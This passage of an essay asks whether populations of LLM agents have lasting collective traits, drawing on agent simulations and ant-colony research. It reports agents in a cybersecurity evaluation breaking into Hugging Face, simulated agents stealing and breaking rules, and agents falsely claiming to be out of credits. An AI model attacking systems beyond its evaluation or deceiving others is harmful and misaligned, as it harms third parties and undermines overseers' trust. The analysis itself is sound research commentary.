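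The effect of one trait could depend on another. Raising openness increased the variance of opinion from 0.53 to 1.38 in disagreeable societies, but reduced it from 0.97 to 0.44 in agreeable ones. This is another non-additive result, like those for defence in honeybees. In the main model, the interaction depends heavily on a few of the nine combinations tested, but it also appeared in two larger Qwen models. A smaller one, Qwen2.5-7B, showed neither this interaction nor the effect of variety, although its societies responded strongly to personality prompts in other ways. These findings are therefore about particular models and may not hold for agent populations in general.

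Bin Tareaf had expected that societies with less polarisation would also be worse at solving problems, and found no such trade-off. Many of the other results were null as well:

- Raising or lowering a single trait had no significant effect on how accurately a society estimated real-world quantities.
- Discussion barely changed the agents' private estimates, whatever the society's composition.
- When the evidence for the better of two candidates was scattered among the agents, only about 12 per cent chose that candidate after discussion.
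- Agents were no more likely to follow others who shared their opinions in one kind of society than in another.

Societies with more replies across the divide made better estimates, with a correlation of 0.41, or 0.24 after adjusting for the agents' individual accuracy and variety. Among societies with the same composition, the correlation averaged 0.11, which could easily be chance. Bin Tareaf withdrew an earlier result, that raising a trait mattered but lowering it didn't, after it disappeared when the number of topics went from two to six. Reporting so many failures makes the remaining positive results more credible, though with eight societies per composition, the study would miss many small effects.

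The study also happened to include three sets of societies with identical composition. Their average variance of opinion differed by at most 0.05, so composition predicts the average outcome well. But each set consisted of new societies, so this doesn't show whether any one society would keep its position relative to the others.

Groups can differ a great deal even when their members come from the same distribution. Durupinar (2026), in *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, simulated crowds of 10 to 26 agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The model updated each agent's mood based on a description of its neighbours' faces, movements and shouts. In 20 evacuations, each with 24 agents and a new random mix of personalities, an average of 22 per cent of agents were still alarmed late in the run, but the share in individual crowds ranged from 0 to 76 per cent.

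A crowd's 76 per cent could reflect an unusually nervous mix of agents, or it could be chance. Running each crowd several times would distinguish between the two, as repeated tests do for ant colonies. Durupinar does report that the mix of personalities affected whether an ambiguous alarm grew into panic, and that the results depended on the language model.

### Memory and cooperation

Changing how much agents remember can matter more than most changes in their personality. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) put 100 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents in a two-dimensional space where they could move and play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Two agents that cooperate each gain a point, and two that defect each lose one. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains two points and the cooperator loses points. Each agent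 had randomly drawn Big Five personality scores. The researchers varied how many past interactions with each neighbour the prompt included, and ran ten populations for 500 steps at each memory length.

| Past interactions in the prompt | Average share of agents cooperating | Average number of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 17.6 |
| 1 | 26% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 14% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 8% | 2.5 |

Without memory, the agents gathered into a large, stable cluster of cooperators. When they remembered one interaction, clusters kept forming and collapsing, and when they remembered three, the agents scattered and defected. Hishiki and colleagues found that the reasons the agents gave for their choices became more negative as the memory grew longer. This might explain the fall in cooperation, although the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its choice.

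Personality also mattered, since more agreeable agents cooperated more when they could remember only one interaction (a correlation of 0.55). When the researchers left personalities out of the prompt, longer memory still reduced cooperation, but most of the cooperation remained. It therefore makes little sense to call Gemini populations cooperative or uncooperative without saying what their prompts contained.

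### A single episode outside the simulations

In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Unlike the experiments above, the incident had a real target and was not designed to study group behaviour.

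The episode is strong evidence that a large group of agents can act together harmfully, but it can't establish a lasting trait. With only one population and one episode, we can't tell whether this group was more inclined to attack than another would have been, or whether it would do so again. The 700 agents also don't count as 700 independent pieces of evidence, because agents that communicate can lead one another to join in. To establish a trait, researchers would have to run many groups through the same evaluation in a sealed environment, then test the same groups on other tasks.

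### Are the results real?

Barrie and Törnberg doubted that the simulations show group behaviour, arguing that the agents may recognise the naming game from their training data and reproduce the known result. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models they questioned all identified it as a two-player game. Repeating the first successful letter, the best strategy for two players, would make it harder for a whole population to agree. Training data also wouldn't explain why a few stubborn agents can overturn a convention, or why different models favour different letters.

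The reply is convincing about which letters win. It can't show that training is irrelevant, because how a model uses its history of matches and failures always depends on training in some way.

A broader criticism comes from Zhou and colleagues, who proposed the PIMMUR principles for simulations of this kind. Agents must have varied profiles and a memory, really interact, and not know which experiment they are in. Prompts must not dictate the outcome, and results must be checked against real human data. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) reports that Zhou's team found that 90 per cent of the studies they audited broke at least one principle. Several of the experiments above would fail too. De Marzo's agents and Baumann and Starnini's agents were identical and had no memory.

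Using identical agents is a serious flaw in a simulation of human society, but it is reasonable in a study of AI agents themselves, because companies do deploy many copies of one model. Prompts that produce the result are a problem in both kinds of study.

Earlier studies reported that AI agents favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary, such as Blue and Gold. Chen tested this in about 4,400 small societies, most with eight agents, using 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. When agents divided ten points between a member of their own group and an outsider, the group label alone had a large effect. But in that version of the task, as in the earlier studies, agents could not keep any points for themselves. When they could, the median effect among the 12 models that had shown a strong effect fell from about 6 points to about 2.

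Some favouritism remained, and it came mainly from experience. After ten rounds of seeing groups favour their own members, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models gave their own side a further 3.5 to 8 points. The favouritism almost vanished when Chen replaced the real history with an invented one in which groups treated everyone equally, and agents favoured outsiders when they read that their group did. For GPT-4.1 mini, the effect of history also dropped from 3.8 points to nothing when Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose.

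Newer models can behave quite differently. After going through the ten rounds, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also showed almost no favouritism. Astra still tended to copy, however, and favoured its own group when Chen gave it an invented history of groups that favoured themselves. Most of the other experiments used models well behind these, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. The exact biases and tipping points in those experiments probably don't apply to current agents, although conformity itself may.

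### Has anyone retested the same population?

| Study | Agents per population | Independent populations | How long each one lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flint Ashery and colleagues | 24 in the main tests | 20 to 40 per model | One run, continuing after agreement |
| Flint and colleagues | 24 in the main tests | 1,000 simulated per model and word pair | Until agreement, or 1,000 rounds |
| De Marzo and colleagues | 50 in the main example | 25 per starting point | One run |
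| Baumann and Starnini | 1,000 | 100 per post, network and starting size | Until sharing stopped |
| Bin Tareaf | 100 in nearly all runs | 991 | 30 rounds |
| Hishiki and colleagues | 100 | 10 per memory length | 500 steps |
| Durupinar | 10 to 26 | 20 to 30 per experiment | One run |
| Chen | 8 in the main tests | About 4,400 | 10 rounds, then up to 20 scripted ones |

Of these eight studies, only Chen's was designed to retest the same societies at fixed times after they formed, but its agents stopped interacting after ten rounds. Chen then wrote several alternative continuations for each agent, such as a betrayal by its own group, and compared how agents responded to them. This is a good way to study the effects of events, but it doesn't test whether societies that differed at the start stayed different.

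The other studies followed each population through a single run. The conventions in the naming game and the opinions of De Marzo's groups persisted within a run, so some differences between populations appear stable as long as nothing else changes. None of the eight studies was designed to estimate repeatability.

A study that did so would be cheap compared with keeping ant colonies for a year, but the researchers would have to choose their model carefully. *Using LLMs to Advance the Cognitive Science of Collectives* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2025) warns that companies sometimes withdraw the models they host, after which nobody can repeat the work. Researchers who ran a model on their own computers could save every agent's memory and restart the same population as often as they liked.

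## Does it make sense to attribute traits to a population of AI agents?

For *Emergence World* (2026), Akkil, Kokku and colleagues at Emergence AI built five copies of a simulated town and let ten AI agents live in each for 15 days. The towns had the same roles, rules and tools, and differed only in the models that the agents ran on. The team gave each population a "key trait". They chose "stability" for the ten Claude agents, because all of them survived and none stole, attacked anyone or burned down a building. They chose "collapse" for the ten Grok agents, because all of them were dead within four days.

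These are not yet traits of particular populations in the biologists' sense. The team ran each town several times and reports similar outcomes, although the published figures come from one run per town. If every Claude town is stable, stability is a trait of Claude populations in general. To attribute a trait to one population, researchers would have to show that it keeps differing from other populations of the same model.

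It makes sense to look for traits in a population of AI agents, because identical agents can settle into different habits and keep them. A trait belongs to the group itself if it persists when members are replaced, survives a change of setting, and predicts the group's behaviour better than the members' separate traits do. Nobody has yet shown that an agent population has a trait that meets all three criteria.

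None of the work on AI agents discussed here makes the detailed comparison with ant colonies that follows. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) comes closest, comparing groups of agents with biological collectives in general. It also stresses that biological collectives rely on simple responses to stimuli and on large numbers, while agents coordinate in natural language.

### Replacing the members

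Copies of a model are more alike than any two ants. Even clonal raider ants of the same age differ in how readily they sting. Copies of a model share all their weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Two such agents can differ only because of their prompts, memories and tools, or by chance, since models usually pick their words partly at random.

These differences can still be large. In the fifth town, Akkil's team mixed agents from four models, and the three that ran on Gemini 3 Flash had violation rates of 7.8, 3.1 and 0.6 per cent. A researcher who saw such differences among ants might suspect worker personality, but with agents one could swap their roles and memories and see whether the rates followed the roles and memories. Using different personas may vary a group less than one would hope, because models with different personas often give a narrower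 range of answers than people do, as Sucholutsky and colleagues point out.

Every new agent in a population comes from its model, much as every new member of a colony comes from its queen. A queen belongs to one colony, so a trait that comes from her can set that colony apart from its neighbours. But a company can run thousands of populations on one model, and they all share any tendency that comes from it.

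The conformity experiments of De Marzo and colleagues provide the best evidence that a group's habit can survive turnover. Their agents had no memory, so each was in effect a new member each time it gave an opinion, yet some groups kept the opinion that an evenly split group would have rejected.

How fast members change could matter, though. Take the conformity formula with β = 2 and a bias of 0.2 towards opinion A. A trapped group of 50 has about 94 per cent of its agents supporting B, and a newcomer who sees this will also choose B about 94 per cent of the time. Replacing agents one by one therefore changes almost nothing. Now suppose that the newcomers arrive together, with their opinions already evenly split:

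| Agents replaced at once | Support for A just afterwards | Chance that an agent then chooses A | Where the group drifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 50 | 24% | 21% | Back to B |
| 30 of 50 | 33% | 36% | To A |

Ant workers die and are replaced a few at a time, but a company can restart all its agents at once. It can also move them to a new model, which is more like replacing a colony's workers with another species. *Indirect tipping* (2026), a study of how agent populations change their conventions, warns that a change of model could make a population vulnerable to changes in convention it used to resist.

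### Changing the setting

Shared tools, files and instructions are somewhat like an ant nest, since they affect which agents meet and what they learn from one another. As with nests, it matters who made them. Instructions from a developer are like a nest dug by another colony, while the 32 articles that the agents in the Claude town added to its constitution are more like a nest they dug themselves. Researchers could swap the constitutions of two towns and see whether the agents' behavior changed with the text.

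The comparison with ants fails where the setting becomes part of the agent. An ant moved to a new nest is still the same ant, but an agent's instructions and memory are part of the input that produces each of its actions. Clearing a population's memory could therefore count as changing its setting or as replacing all its members. It is probably best to report exactly what changed and not argue about which description is right.

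Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* that interaction changes an agent's context but not the model's weights. If someone deploys the agents elsewhere without that context, the behaviour they developed together may disappear.

How firmly a population holds a habit can also depend on which habit would replace it. In *Indirect tipping*, the share of agents needed to overturn a convention varied with the convention that would replace it. A single score for a population's "stubbornness" could therefore mislead, just as a single score for aggression could mislead for some ant colonies, which are consistently aggressive towards their own species but not towards others.

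### Predicting the group from its members

The third criterion is easier to apply to agents than to ants. An ant may behave strangely when alone, but Baumann and Starnini note that a language model given the same prompt behaves the same way in a test as in a population. Researchers can therefore test an agent in exactly the situations it would meet in the group.

Whether the group then has a trait beyond its members' traits depends on what one measures in the members. An agent's first choice is a poor predictor of the group's choice. Flint and colleagues found that single Llama agents preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". However, a table of the agent's responses to every possible history did predict how often populations would choose each word.

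Even with this table, we can't predict which word a particular small population will settle on, because that depends on chance. Once the population has settled, we can predict what it will do tomorrow very well from its current word, but not from tests of fresh agents. Testing each agent with its memory intact would work just as well, since the convention is stored only in the agents' memories. But the agents have those memories because they interacted, so the members explain the group's habit only after the group has changed them.

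*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) offers a more general way to distinguish integrated groups from loose collections of agents. It uses information theory to measure synergy, a property of how the parts of a group relate to the whole. A high score would be evidence that each member's behaviour depends on that of the others, but a group could coordinate closely for an hour without having a lasting trait.

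### Reproduction and boundaries

Agent populations don't usually produce daughter populations. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates a kind of evolution in which users copy the model and attitude of other users' more successful agents. But this selects among agents within a population, while selection in harvester ants can act on whole colonies, because some leave more offspring colonies than others. If a company copied its most successful teams of agents together with their memories, that would be closer to colony reproduction.

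If a population doesn't reproduce as a group, we can't explain its trait by saying the trait evolved because it helped the population. The population can still have the trait, just as guppy shoals have traits.

A more serious problem is that a population of agents lacks a clear boundary. Ants of one colony usually share a nest and attack strangers, but an agent can exchange messages with several groups and leave them all within minutes. In the attack on Hugging Face, many of the agents that communicated did not join in, so a researcher who wanted to retest "the population" would first have to decide whether to include them. Before measuring a trait, researchers need a rule for membership, such as counting every agent that can write to a particular message board, and they need to use the same rule when they retest.

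### What tests of single agents miss

The strongest reason to assess populations is that interaction can change what agents do. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) had groups of three agents discuss moral dilemmas over several rounds. The agents became more willing to accept an act that broke a moral rule but produced a better overall result. A developer who tested the model only on its own would not have seen this shift. Johnson (2026) argues in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that when agents compete for limited resources such as charging slots, making them smarter can make the group do worse. If so, better individual scores don't guarantee a better result for the group.

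Ferrarotti and colleagues compare the problem to an old debate in psychology about whether people's behaviour comes mainly from their lasting traits or from their situation. In their analogy, an agent's training corresponds to the person and its interactions with other agents correspond to the situation, and neither alone is enough to explain what a group does.

They also answer the objection that models trained on similar data all behave alike. They argue that agents with identical training can still produce different group outcomes because of different starting conditions, contacts and histories. The naming game supports this argument. However, they don't establish that such differences last, and some of the variety they cite is between different models.

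Agents seem to have behaved differently in Akkil's mixed town than in towns of their own kind. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions when they lived only with other Grok agents, but in 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. The team thinks that the better-behaved majority restrained them. The team may be right, but the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and the comparison uses one run of each town. The all-Grok town also lasted only four days, so its rate comes from a short and violent period. The change in the Claude agents, from no violations to 3 in 8,168 actions, is too small to interpret.

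### Three ways to be wrong about a group trait

A tendency that seems to belong to a population may come from the model behind some of its agents. Akkil and colleagues found that two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations. Calling that town violent would mostly describe those two agents, and the town might have been peaceful with two others in their place.

The tendency may also come from the experiment's design. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, ran populations of 12 agents that played a game in groups of four. In each round, an agent received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pot. The program multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally among the group, so each point an agent gave returned 0.4 points to that agent and 1.6 to the group in total.

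In some populations, the researchers privately asked each agent after every round what the others typically gave and what one ought to give, and included the answers in later prompts. This raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 points in all four models. Asking about the norm therefore changed the behaviour that the norm was supposed to explain, so a population that looks generous when its agents are asked these questions might look less generous when they aren't.

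Muralidharan and colleagues also warn that the same level of cooperation can have different causes. Agents might give generously because they expect others to, because they copy what they see, or because generous agents get better partners. Two populations with equal cooperation scores could therefore respond very differently to a newcomer that gives nothing. A population's score can still be useful, but it may stop predicting the population's behavior once conditions change.

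A tendency may also be an accident of one run. If 20 populations of the same model each settle at random, with equal odds, on either convention Q or an alternative, about ten will end up with each. Calling one of them "a Q population" is accurate as long as it keeps using Q, but one run can't show whether the model, the prompt or chance led it to Q.

### Is a group with a trait also an agent?

Philosophers have a stricter idea of when a group acts in its own right. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List defines an intentional agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on both. He argues that some organised groups, such as companies, courts and states, meet these conditions. Economists explain what a firm does by treating it as an agent with goals, and if our best explanations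 require this, we have a provisional reason to think that the firm really is an agent.

Many groups fail this test. The pedestrians on a street are not an agent, because treating them as one doesn't make their behaviour any easier to explain. Cooperation isn't enough to make a group an agent. List says that when workers go on strike, the agents are still the individual workers.

List's argument that a group's views can differ from its members' views applies well to AI agents. Suppose three agents must decide whether to release a program, which they should do only if it works, is secure and is legal. The first agent doubts only that it works, the second only that it is secure and the third only that it is legal, so all three oppose the release. But if they vote on each condition separately, each passes by two votes to one, and the group releases a program that no member wanted released. We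 could predict this from the members' views, but only if we asked them about all three conditions and knew the voting rule.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. It excludes cases where every outcome satisfies the goal equally, since anything can count as pursuing such a goal.

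To illustrate this, they simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the result by treating each country as one agent. When the median vote decided, the error was 89 per cent smaller than if they had assumed that nothing would change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the error was 9 per cent larger. Collective agency is therefore a matter of degree in this account and depends on how a group combines its members' choices. List would count such predictive success as good evidence of agency, but not as agency itself.

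Not everyone accepts that groups are agents over and above their members. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) contrasts List and Philip Pettit's account with one that draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, in which individuals synchronise their intentions.

We can attribute traits to populations without settling this dispute, because a trait in the biologists' sense requires no beliefs or goals. Traffic can be consistently slower in one city than in another, even though traffic has no goals. Similarly, a population of agents that leans towards the letter M has a tendency, but we have no reason to think it has a goal. Calling a population reckless doesn't make it responsible for what it does, or excuse the company that runs it.

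### A test modelled on ant colonies

Researchers could test whether agent populations have traits of their own by studying them much as biologists study colonies. They would form perhaps 20 populations on each of several models, with the same prompts and rules, and let the agents within each population interact until their behaviour settled. The populations should be fairly small, since large ones may all end up the same. The researchers would then measure a behaviour such as cooperation or rule-breaking several times, and let the populations keep running between measurements.

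One great advantage of studying agents instead of ants is that researchers can save a population and test a copy without changing the original. But copies from a single moment show only how much chance affects the result. To learn whether a difference lasts, researchers have to return to the original later.

Suppose that the scores vary as follows. (The figures are invented.)

| Source of variation | Variance |
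|---|---|
| Lasting differences between models | 0.40 |
| Lasting differences between populations of the same model | 0.10 |
| Differences between occasions for the same population | 0.50 |

If the researchers pool all the populations and ignore which model each one runs on, repeatability is

R = (0.40 + 0.10) / (0.40 + 0.10 + 0.50) = 0.50

This is about as high as the repeatability of wall building in rock ants, and it would be tempting to conclude that agent populations have strong personalities. But among populations of one model, the differences between models disappear from both halves of the fraction:

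R = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.50) ≈ 0.17

Differences between models therefore account for four fifths of the lasting variation. Pooling the models is the same mistake as pooling several ant species and calling the differences between species colony personality.

An R of 0.17 would still be worth knowing about. One test would be a poor measure of a population's trait, but the average of 20 tests would have a reliability of 0.10/(0.10 + 0.50/20), or 0.80. More tests would also make the trait easier to detect. If researchers tested 20 populations of one model five times each, they would miss a difference of this size more than a third of the time, but with 20 tests each they would almost never miss it.

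The next step is to change the task and the setting. Bin Tareaf notes that rewording or reordering the questions can shift measurements of a model's personality, so the researchers should at least reword the prompts. They could also swap shared files between populations and include a neutral task as a control. Using a neutral discussion topic, Bin Tareaf found that one measure had failed to replicate across models because of how the models answered questions in general, not because their societies differed.

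Finally, the researchers would replace the agents a few at a time with fresh copies until no original members remained, leaving some populations unchanged for comparison. They would also test the members separately, with and without their memories. If the populations kept their ranking, and their past scores predicted their later scores better than the members' scores did, there would be good reason to say that the trait belonged to the population.

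Parts of this design already exist. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* followed populations of 512 for 2,000 generations, with 100 independent runs for each game and group size, while users kept switching to agents that had done better. But it averaged the last 100 generations across runs. Testing for population traits would require comparing the runs to see whether those that differed in generation 1,000 still differed in generation 2,000. A fairer test would also hold the mix of models constant, since switching to another model changes the kind of agent in the population as well as the individual agents.

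### What assessing a population would add

Akkil and colleagues argue that safety assessments should cover the whole deployed system, including the agents, their environment and the feedback between them. This is reasonable where agents run together for weeks. A group assessment could show which habit a population has settled into, how many disruptive agents it would take to change that habit, and whether the population would recover. When Muralidharan's team disrupted their populations, the agents' expectations of one another recovered faster than their contributions did.

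A group assessment should also measure several behaviours. The "stable" Claude town had no recorded crimes, but it had the most confirmed deception of the five towns. In 18 cases, agents told others they were out of credits, or nearly out, when the records showed otherwise. A one-word trait alone would have given no reason to look for this deception.

Assessing each population would be unnecessary if nearly all the lasting variation between populations came from the model, because testing a few populations of each model would be enough. It would also be unnecessary if tests of single agents in realistic situations predicted the group's behaviour, as they did for Baumann and Starnini's cascades. For agents that remember weeks of conversation, though, watching the population itself may take less work than testing agents individually.
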